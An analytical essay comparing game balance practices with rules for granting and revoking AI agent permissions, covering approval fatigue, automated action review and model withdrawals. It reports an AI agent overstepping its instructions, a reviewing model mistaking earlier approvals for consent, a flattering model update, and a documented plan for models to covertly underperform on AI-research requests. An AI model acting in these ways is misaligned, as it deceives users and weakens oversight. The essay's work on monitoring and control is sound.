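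AI companies set their risk tiers largely by tests before release, because a mistake could do much more harm than it would in a game. The owner of a hacked server, unlike a player in Anything Goes, never agreed to face the strongest options. Waiting for evidence from use also works badly for rare events. If a company sees no serious misuse in *n* uses, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million uses without an incident, the rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 incidents in a billion uses.

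Popularity is also the wrong measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Pokémon players want to win, so their choices are some evidence of which Pokémon are strong. People mostly use AI models for ordinary work, so the most popular model is not necessarily the most dangerous. GPT-6 Cyber would look harmless by this measure because OpenAI lets so few people use it.

Tests before release have the opposite weakness, because they find only what the testers thought to look for. Companies therefore keep watching their models after release. Anthropic keeps data from Fable for 30 days by default to monitor safety. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

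Tests seem useful for deciding who gets a new model at first, and its record in use can later justify moving an agent up or down a tier. But a company can enforce access tiers only on models it hosts, since people who download a model's weights can remove the safeguards.

### Strong in one field only

A single scale of strength would rank some models wrongly. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities. A scale that averaged performance across law, medicine and customer service might rank this model below a much less dangerous general model.

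General models are uneven too. In Anthropic's published comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of simulated robot control, against 39.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead on one measure of knowledge work, with a rating of 1800 against 1785. It makes more sense to rate each dangerous field separately, as both companies do. Anthropic has a separate threshold for automated AI research, for instance, and judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed it because the model was not close to replacing the company's own researchers and engineers.

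Smogon is similarly precise when it bans a move, an ability or an item but leaves the Pokémon legal. Fable is a little like a Pokémon without its most dangerous move. The battle simulator can always identify a banned move by its name, but dangerous cybersecurity work has no clear boundary. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both begin with finding it, so the software that checks requests will sometimes misclassify them.

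### A modest model with good tools

In *Magic*, the strength of a card depends on the rest of the deck. Vivi Ornitier caused the most trouble in decks that also contained Agatha's Soul Cauldron, and Wizards of the Coast had to decide which of the two to ban. In Pokémon, strength can also depend on an item. Some Pokémon can transform during a battle if they hold a particular stone, and Smogon counts the transformed version separately. According to figures in Marty's thread for an older generation of the games, the transformed Swampert was on 9.2% of OverUsed teams in late 2022 and ordinary Swampert was on 0.7%, so a single rating for "Swampert" would have been wrong for at least one of them.

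Tools can make a similar difference to an AI model. Suppose a modest model writes a working exploit in only 2% of its attempts, and its user has a program that automatically checks whether an exploit works. The user can let the agent try 100 times and keep whatever succeeds. By the formula behind Smogon's cutoff, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 = 87%.

This assumes the attempts are independent. They probably aren't, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a test that gave the model one attempt and no checking program would badly understate what the user can do with it.

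In its Linux test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol the same research software. This made the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed or what GPT-5.6 Sol could do with better software. Companies should therefore test a model with the best tools its users are likely to have, allow it several attempts, and retest old models when much better tools appear. Smogon has an easier job because it has a complete list of the items a Pokémon can hold, whereas anyone can write a new tool for an agent.

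## Permissions that are earned and lost

A shop's agent drafts replies to customers who want refunds, and an employee reads every draft before sending it. After several hundred drafts that needed no changes, the shop lets the agent send replies itself. Later, customers complain about wrong refund amounts, so the shop withdraws that permission and goes back to reading drafts.

### Whose record is it?

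The shop could draw at least four conclusions from those several hundred drafts, depending on who it thinks has earned something:

| Who gets the credit | What the shop concludes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Any agent using this model may send refund replies | Another agent has different instructions and tools |
| This deployment | The shop's agent may send any email | Legal complaints are harder than refunds |
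| One skill | The shop's agent may send refund replies | Every other skill needs its own record |
| The user | This employee may let agents send emails unread | A careful employee doesn't make the next agent accurate |

Crediting one skill is the safest choice and also the slowest. Games usually credit the player's account, which is simple but easier to abuse.

### Ranked matches and computing time

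*League of Legends* makes new players wait before they can enter ranked matches, which determine their official standing. PCGamesN's *League of Legends ranked requirements to change as Riot tackles smurfs* gives the old requirements as reaching level 30 and owning at least 20 champions. In patch 14.15, Riot Games also began requiring ten unranked matches on the main map. Dot Esports quotes Riot's lead gameplay designer, who explained that some new players reach level 30 against computer opponents or in ARAM, a mode with random champions, which leaves Riot with too little evidence of how good they are at the main game.

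A player can apparently lose all ten matches and still qualify, so the rule is mostly a way to collect information. But it shows that a long record in one mode may be little help in predicting how a player will do in another, even for the same person in the same game.

*Screeps* is closer to AI agents' situation because its players write programs that control automated units called creeps. The game limits how long each player's program may run in each tick, or turn. With a limit of 100 CPU, the game stops the program after 100 milliseconds, even if it hasn't finished. Screeps' *How does CPU limit work* explains that a slow program would otherwise hold up the turn for everybody.

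Players originally paid for a higher limit. Screeps' *Game situation review* (2016) announced that the limit would instead depend on a player's Global Control Level, which rises as their creeps deliver energy to certain structures. A player at level *g* would get

20 + 10*g* CPU, up to 300.

A new player at level 1 would therefore get 30 CPU, a player at level 10 would get 120, and the limit would stop rising at level 28. According to Screeps' *Global Control Level*, players now start with a limit of 20 CPU and need an item called a CPU Unlock before their level raises that limit.

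A player who loses every room on the map keeps this level forever. Control of a room lapses if the player stops maintaining it, and another player can claim it. An agent's permission could also be permanent or lapse without upkeep. Permanent permission is riskier, because a *Screeps* player can replace a good program with a terrible one and keep the full allowance. This does little harm in the game, since the limit still protects everyone else's turn. A shop that replaced the model behind its refund agent and kept the old permissions would be taking a much bigger risk.

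### Second accounts

A smurf is a second account that an experienced player uses to play against weaker opponents or to escape the consequences of bad behavior. Both uses work because the new account has no record. In 2023 Valve permanently banned 90,000 *Dota 2* smurf accounts and said it had traced each one to its owner's main account, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve bans thousands of Dota 2 smurfing accounts, threatens greater future punishments*. TechRadar's *Valve has banned 90,000 Dota 2 Smurf accounts* reports that main accounts could also face penalties, up to a permanent ban.

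People can also buy a good record. *League of Legends Adding New Ranked Requirements to Combat Smurfs* describes a trade in accounts that are already leveled up, where the buyer gets a real history that belongs to a different player.

Both problems have close equivalents for agents. A user can delete an agent with a bad record and create a new one in seconds. And when a company puts a new model behind an existing agent's name, the new model inherits the old model's record, much as the buyer of a game account inherits the seller's.

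Valve responded by linking every account to one owner. *Screeps* makes second accounts less attractive by giving each new one only the minimum allowance. For agents, starting with few permissions is probably the more useful rule. If a new agent has fewer permissions than one with a mediocre record, nobody gains by discarding that record and starting over with a new agent.

### The Digital Apprentice

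Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a full set of rules for earning and losing permissions. They argue that existing scales, such as the five levels of Feng and colleagues, describe levels of autonomy without specifying how an agent moves between them. In their design an agent has a separate tier for each skill:

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
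| Pre-L0 | Watches and produces nothing | Works as usual |
| L0 | Writes drafts that have no outside effect | Reviews every draft |
| L1 | Produces work intended for use | Approves each piece before it takes effect |
| L2 | Does the task alone | Steps in only for exceptions |

A person can move the agent from watching to L0 after an observation period. Each later promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The system calculates it over a window, meaning a fixed number of consecutive outputs, and promotes the agent only if all of these are true:

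- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is at or below a set limit.
- If the company has a reliable automatic scorer, enough of the outputs reach a set quality.
- A person has explicitly authorized the promotion.

Weber and Taneja don't specify most of the numbers. Suppose the shop uses windows of 50 drafts and a correction limit of 6%, and the employee corrects 12 drafts in the first window, then 9, 6 and 3 in the next three. The correction rate falls from 24% to 6%, so the agent qualifies after 200 drafts, provided that any scorer agrees and the shop's manager signs.

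Read literally, the requirement to improve would exclude an agent that never needs a correction, because it can't improve on zero. The requirement is also easy to pass by luck. If an agent's true correction rate stays at 6%, a window of 50 will still have fewer corrections than an earlier one about 41% of the time. The fixed limit probably accounts for most of the rule's effect.

The system automatically lowers the agent's tier when the correction rate rises above a second limit, or when the agent's inputs differ too much from those it has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorization. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because a needless promotion can result in wrong refunds, which are worse than the extra reviewing caused by a needless demotion.

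A low correction rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring the reviewers and occasionally planting errors to see whether they notice. The problem is worst at L2, where people are supposed to review less. Suppose the shop demotes its agent after more than five corrections in 50 replies, and the agent's true error rate jumps to 15%. If the employee reads every reply and catches every error, the agent has a 78% chance of being demoted after the next 50 replies. If the employee reads only a fifth of the replies, the chance is 0.4%. The shop could calculate the rate using only the replies that somebody read, but it would then take 250 replies to collect 50.

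Weber and Taneja work at Pheo, a company building a system along these lines. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one AI model writing answers and another scoring them from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system organized an expert's materials into a guide. It fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, then returned to 0.957 with a different way of generating answers. These results suggest that software can detect a drop in quality and respond to it, though Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals. The pilot didn't test promotion or demotion, so it doesn't show that agents promoted under these rules deserve their new tier.

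### Checks instead of corrections

Software can also collect evidence that doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose this for coding agents. Their system treats an agent's statement that it has finished as a claim, and looks for an independent check, such as a test, that ran after the agent's last edit. An agent needs particular evidence, called a gate, for each level of autonomy:

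| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with approval | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report of how often work went unchecked |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim checked or marked as unchecked, and no leaked passwords or keys |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on one another's work | Traceable hand-offs, and checks behind at least 95% of claims |
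| L4 | Merge and release code within a set policy | A signed history for each change, and tasks confirmed by independent tests |

An agent earns a permission level for one class of tasks and loses it automatically if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

Khan and Kumar K S built the part that records evidence and ran it on 45 real sessions. They estimate that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without a check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 136 (42%) had a check between the edit and the claim, which is less than half of what L3 would require.

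The gates are only a proposal. All 45 sessions came from one developer using one product, and the software couldn't detect tests that the developer ran separately. The prototype also counts a check even if the code failed it, which would have to change before anyone used the prototype to grant permissions.

A tired reviewer can't inflate an agent's record in Soei, as one can in the Digital Apprentice, but Soei needs work that software can check. A coding agent can run a test after each edit, but there is no standard test for whether a reply to an angry customer was tactful.

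### What Claude Code users do

Most users have no formal promotion rule and simply change their settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

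Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Part of the increase could be automatic, because somebody who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it and has less need to interrupt. A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. If the shift from 20% to 40% accounted for the entire rise, and sessions of both kinds had equally many turns, users would have to interrupt in 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when not:

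0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, and 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%.

A gap that large seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who dislike the agent probably quit long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have trusted it more from the start.

Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of careful supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

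Some of the evidence fits earned trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But among all users, the longest turns grew steadily over about the same period, from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when new models came out. Jumps would be likely if users had been responding only to the model's abilities, so their experience with the product seems to matter as well.

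### Trust, habit or fatigue

High approval rates alone don't prove much about fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the 93% rate mentioned earlier, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them.

The August article also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently read some of what it asks them to approve. However, a user may reject a plan because another approach is better, not because the plan seems dangerous.

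In a more informative experiment from the same article, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue could explain this drop, but it can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the commands early on. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from other software. They also had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects. People protecting their own files might do better.

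Trust in a reliable agent can have the same result even when no one is tired. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 695 documented incidents and found cases in which supervision lapsed while the system was still working as expected. Incident records can't show how common this is, but it is a problem for any earned permission, because the good track record that justifies the permission also gives people a reason to stop watching.

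Users' settings suggest that they also grant permissions for convenience. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Such a rule isn't based on the agent's track record, and it stays in place however the agent performs.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that this is better than constant permission requests but notes that 11% still get through. Adding human review would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

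Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. Cursor, which has a similar feature, also reports in Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough requests. The experiment's numbers are striking enough that the basic finding is probably right, even if the exact rates would differ in ordinary work.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. New users now start with a degree of autonomy that many earlier users took hundreds of sessions to adopt, so neither the user nor the agent has to earn it. But the agent can still lose it. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code automatically returns to asking for approval.

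### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that its agent gets fewer than 1% of refunds wrong. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of *n* replies in a row without a failure would be 0.99^*n*. The shop needs this chance to be at most 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1.

It therefore needs 299 replies without a failure. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes about ten times as many:

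| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 20 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 days |
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 years |

Good agents often fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The shop could decide in advance to allow one failure, but it would then need 473 runs.

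The test is also vulnerable to the equivalent of second accounts. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. If the shop sets up 20 copies and promotes any that pass, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, although none is better than the others. Restarting the count after each failure also lets such an agent pass eventually, after about 1,900 runs on average to get 299 clean ones in a row. A company should therefore set the number of runs beforehand and keep failed attempts on the record.

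The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the shop's employee noticed only 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, 299 apparently clean runs would show only that the true failure rate was below about 7%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate would take about 2,200 clean runs, so checking a few hundred runs carefully gives better evidence than glancing at a few thousand.

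### When the count has to restart

The shop's 299 clean replies came from one model, with one set of instructions and tools, handling a particular mix of requests. A change to any of these could make the record misleading. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, take a strict approach and tie each certificate to a specific version of an agent. They also require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for higher levels of autonomy, but they chose this design rule without deriving it from evidence.

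Restarting the count from zero after every update would make some permissions impossible to earn. At 20 runs a day, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes five months, and companies now release new models every couple of months. The shop would have to keep using an old model or never finish the count.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) suggests restarting only part of the record. It separates whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. For example, tests of a trading agent in calm markets remain accurate during a crash, but they no longer justify letting it trade alone, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system tracks what each piece of evidence depends on and rechecks only what a change affects. Shajari's tests in a simulated trading setting show that the software can reduce and restore an agent's authority as designed,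 but not that doing so prevents harm.

When the model changes, it is hard to say which of the old evidence still applies, because the model influences everything the agent does. Khan and Kumar K S propose replaying the same tasks on the old and new versions. The shop could save its last 299 refund requests and run the new model on them in an afternoon, without sending anything. This would catch many problems, though agents may behave differently when tested, and old requests won't include whatever customers ask next month. The shop could also count each run on the old model as a fraction of a run on the new one, but nobody seems to have measured what the fraction should be.

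A change of task is easier to miss, because the agent's name and software stay the same. Suppose 90% of refund requests are simple and 10% involve disputed charges. A record of 299 clean replies then includes only about 30 disputes, and 30 clean replies rule out only failure rates above about 10%. If disputes later become half of the work, the shop can no longer be confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The shop could have seen this by counting disputes separately, but at two disputes a day, it would have taken about 150 days to reach 299.

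A model that reviews an agent's actions can apply even one earlier approval too broadly, for example by treating permission to delete one old file as permission to delete a folder. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewing model let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

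For most updates, a partial demotion is probably a reasonable compromise. The shop could have its employee approve refund replies again until the new model has completed 29 without a failure, which takes a day and a half and rules out a failure rate of 10% or more. It could then let the agent send small refunds alone but keep large ones under review until the count reaches 299.

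## How fast limits change and who decides

A company that sets limits on agents also has to decide how often to review those limits, how fast to act when something goes wrong, and who has the final say. Game studios have had routines for these decisions for years. Changes to AI products since 2025 have often been much faster and less orderly.

### From a signal to a patch

A balance patch starts with a signal, such as a win rate above a limit. Designers choose a change, estimate its effect, release it and check the result. Riot Games' *Join Us for a Patch Cycle!* announced that *League of Legends* developers would post their discussions and decisions during one such cycle on Twitter from June 4 to June 19, 2019.

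Riot Games uses its limits to identify the champions that need attention. It deals first with those that are too strong, then with those that are weak in every group of players, and then with those that suit only one or two groups. The designers have no formula for choosing whether to cut a champion's damage or slow its attacks.

After each patch, Riot Games compares the win rates it expected with the ones it got. Suppose designers strengthen a rarely banned champion that wins 48.5% of its matches, expecting its win rate to reach 50.5%, but it reaches 52.5%. The champion is still within the limits, so the usual test would not flag it, but Riot may scale back the change anyway because the designers overshot by two points.

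Riot also counts its buffs and nerfs. After the 2019 World Championship, professional play paused, so Riot had fewer reasons to nerf champions and released a run of patches that were mostly buffs. This can cause power creep, a gradual rise in the strength of everything in a game. Riot can't detect power creep from average win rates, because every match has a winner and a loser, so the average stays at 50% however strong the champions become. If more than half of the champion changes in successive patches are buffs, Riot now also considers nerfing, in each of the game's five positions, the champion with the highest presence in professional play and the one with the highest combination of win rate and ban rate among skilled players. Riot nerfed Ornn and Aphelios, among others, under these new rules, although they hadn't crossed its usual limits.

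The same count might be useful for agents. Users complain when an agent asks too many questions, but few complain about a permission that hasn't caused trouble yet, so companies will probably loosen limits several times over a few months without incidents. A company that noticed this could review its riskiest permissions without waiting for an incident.

Riot Games applies different rules to new and reworked champions for about a month. Players are still learning how to use them and fight them, so Riot expects early win rates to be misleading. Instead, it estimates how strong a champion should be at release and how fast its results should improve, and plans what to do if the estimates are wrong. Early figures for a new AI model are probably misleading too, but an agent that handles money should have tighter limits during its first month.

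In the mobile game *Wild Rift*, Riot Games considers an emergency hotfix, rather than waiting for the next patch, if a champion wins more than 56% of its matches across the board. Riot calls its numbers guidelines. A win rate six points above 50% exceeds the margin of error after about 280 games, while a win rate one point above takes 10,000. The most urgent balance problems are the easiest to detect. The worst failures of AI agents may be very rare, which would make them hard to detect.

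### A patch the day before a tournament

Valve used to release a couple of big gameplay patches for *Dota 2* each year. In February 2018 the game's lead developer, known as IceFrog, announced a trial of about six months with small patches every second Thursday. According to TechSpot's *Valve is testing a new way to update Dota 2 regularly*, players would also see recent changes to heroes during a match.

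IceFrog's announcement didn't explain the reasons. GosuGamers' *Daeja's View* guessed that Valve wanted changes players could absorb and a pace its developers could keep up. PC Gamer's *Dota 2's new rapid update schedule is a positive step* added that Valve communicated badly with players, and that a fixed schedule at least told them when the next patch would come, which was their most common question.

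The schedule soon conflicted with professional play. In April, Valve released a patch that changed items and heroes just as teams were gathering for Epicenter XL, a major tournament. Most teams had 24 hours or less to prepare, according to Kotaku Australia. They were competing for points that could lead to an invitation to The International, which offered millions of dollars in prizes.

Valve responded within days. Engadget's *Valve won't release 'Dota 2' patches during major tournaments* (2018) quotes the company's announcement that any patch due during a major would come out after the event. This gave professionals a stable game during majors while ordinary players still got frequent changes. Some other games have a tournament mode that stays one or more patches behind the public version. A business might similarly want an AI company to leave an agent unchanged while it is closing the annual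 accounts, for example.

### Late patches at ten championships

Riot Games writes the rules of *League of Legends* and also runs its World Championship. In *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship*, published in October 2026, Haewoon Kwak of Indiana University examined all ten championships from 2016 to 2025. Riot released the version of the game used at each one 5 to 21 days before play began. Football's rule-makers approved their changes for the 2025/26 season in March, and these normally took effect in July. Such changes need a three-quarters majority on a board where FIFA shares the votes with the four British associations.

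For each team, Kwak measured how often it had picked each champion in the previous 100 days. He then checked whether Riot had strengthened or weakened that champion in patches the team hadn't yet played. The study covers 1,097 championship games and 1,090 champion changes in 40 patches. AI agents classified the changes from the patch notes. Kwak classified 120 of the changes himself without seeing the agents' answers, and agreed with them 89% of the time on whether a change was a buff, a nerf or neither.

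On average, 33% of a team's earlier picks were champions that Riot had since weakened overall, and 8% were champions it had strengthened. The first figure is between one and two of the five champions a team plays in each game. The weakened share varied widely between teams in the same tournament, and in 2023 it was 17% for G2 Esports and 44% for NRG, though both had won their regional leagues.

Riot's published rules make this likely because they target the champions that professionals pick and ban most. Riot weakened 52% of the champions in the top tenth by picks and bans, and strengthened 1%. In the bottom 80%, it weakened 6% and strengthened 23%. Teams that relied on the most popular champions therefore tended to lose the most.

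It is unclear whether any of this changed who won. Kwak combined each team's buffs and nerfs into one score. In an otherwise even game, a team whose score was one standard deviation better than its opponent's had an estimated advantage of 1.3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a disadvantage of 0.9 points to an advantage of 3.7. With only ten tournaments, the analysis could easily miss a real effect smaller than about 3.4 points.

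Opponents may also cancel some of a buff's benefit by banning the strengthened champion. Teams in the top third for helpful buffs faced 0.22 bans a game on their strengthened main champions, compared with an expected 0.10. Results from single tournaments are also inconclusive. The quarterfinalist with the most helpful buffs won the title in four of the ten years, but Samsung Galaxy won in 2017 after the worst overall changes of any quarterfinalist.

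Kwak argues that a team shouldn't have to prove a patch cost it the title, since nobody can replay a championship under different rules. He proposes four safeguards that would apply beforehand:

- Riot announces the timetable early and then freezes the game, with narrow exceptions for critical bugs and exploits.
- It publishes its goals and how the planned changes affect each team.
- An independent panel that includes players and teams reviews the changes, and Riot publishes a reasoned reply.
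- Teams can challenge a decision, and get an answer before the tournament starts.

An early freeze could lock in an imbalance that a later patch would have fixed. Teams also have an incentive to defend the champions they play best, so Kwak wants reviewers to apply common criteria and wouldn't give any team a veto. He hasn't tested the safeguards. Riot uses independent arbitrators in one region for disputes over contracts and money, but Kwak found no documented equivalent for disputes over balance.

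### Changes that lasted days or weeks

AI companies can change a product for all its users at once, and so, in effect, can a government. These are five changes from 2025 and 2026:

| Change | Who made it | How long it lasted | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more flattering GPT-4o | OpenAI | About 5 days | No advance announcement |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | Anthropic | 34 days | A message in the product |
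| A bug that erased Claude Code's earlier reasoning | Anthropic, by accident | 15 days | None, since Anthropic didn't know |
| An instruction telling Claude Code to write less | Anthropic | 4 days | None mentioned in Anthropic's account |
| Withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after an order from the US Commerce Department | 19 days | None |

The first four changed how a model behaved without changing its permissions. They still matter for permissions because an agent that earned a permission in February could have kept it in March while doing worse work under the same name.

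OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025. The new version flattered people, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company had decided this was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

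Some expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. But automated test results were good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, which were a poor guide to this fault because people often enjoy flattery. It has since promised to let doubts about a model's behavior block a release even when the metrics are good. It also promised to announce subtle changes, since it had not announced this one in advance.

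Anthropic took much longer to find its problems in Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the three changes affected different users at different times, so the product seemed to be getting worse at random. The company began investigating in early March 2026 but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

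The instruction to write less had passed weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop in performance. If this means three percentage points, and the tasks succeed about half the time, each version would need about 2,200 independent runs before the drop reached two standard errors. A game studio with millions of matches has enough data to detect a drop that small, but a company testing an agent on a few hundred tasks doesn't.

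Anthropic told users about the change to the default level of reasoning, and they could switch back, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Telling people about a change is evidently a weak safeguard if they have to act to avoid it. Anthropic restored the old default after users said they would rather have the more intelligent version and choose less reasoning for simple tasks. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits and promised gradual releases and soak periods (time to watch a change before releasing it more widely) for changes that might make its models less capable.

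### A letter at 5:21 p.m.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter. Such a letter immediately requires a company to have a license to export something, without public comment on a proposed rule. Just Security, a law and policy site, says the government doesn't publish these letters and that the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

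The two sides gave very different accounts of the reason. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said that the weakness could help someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details, and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible and the facts unclear.

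The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter to block the reported technique, but the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government more early access to future models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the government's handling as "flip-flopping".

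Riot gave teams at least five days to adapt to its late patches, while customers who had built on Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday evening, though they could still use Anthropic's older models. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), the shutdown shows American developers that, until Congress acts, their main products can disappear with little warning.

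### How often to review an agent's limits

AI agents are improving so quickly that limits can become outdated even if nobody changes them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which largely involve software. After *t* months, the length has grown by a factor of

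2^(*t*/3.6).

METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tests. If the trend continues, a company that sets limits for such an agent will find this at its next review:

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length | Task length at the next review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 29.5 hours |
| 1 month | 21% | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 78% | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
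| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

Reviewing the limits every two weeks keeps them from falling far out of date, whereas a company that reviews them every six months could spend weeks supervising agents that handle tasks three times as long as it planned for. A person who could check a day's work properly may not be able to check a week's. The longer tasks don't make the agents three times as dangerous, though, and a model that completes half of its 27-hour tasks still fails at the rest.

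For any one company, this growth comes in jumps, mostly when its agent gets a new model. If that happens every two months, the average jump is about 47%. It therefore makes sense to review limits whenever the model changes, as well as on a regular schedule.

More frequent reviews leave less time to gather evidence between them. The shop in the earlier example needs 15 days of clean runs to rule out even a 1% failure rate, one day longer than the gap between fortnightly reviews. The shop could reduce this problem by tightening a limit as soon as it sees a failure, and loosening one only at a scheduled review and only if it has enough clean runs.

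### Notice and appeal

Riot Games published its limits partly so that players could hold its designers accountable. A player who dislikes a nerf can check whether the champion crossed a limit, and Riot says players cite the limits when they argue with one another about its decisions.

Nobody could make a similar check in June 2026, because there was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards must be before a government should act. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. It would be the closest equivalent to Riot's table of limits, although the companies writing it have an obvious interest in setting a high threshold for withdrawing a product.

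The government's own rules are harder to examine. The government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In early August it reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but didn't publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

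Companies can also hide limits from their users. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the models would detect requests aimed at developing advanced language models and become less helpful without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic agreed within days of the launch to make this limit visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Users who don't know about a limit can't object to it, and may blame a poor answer on their question.

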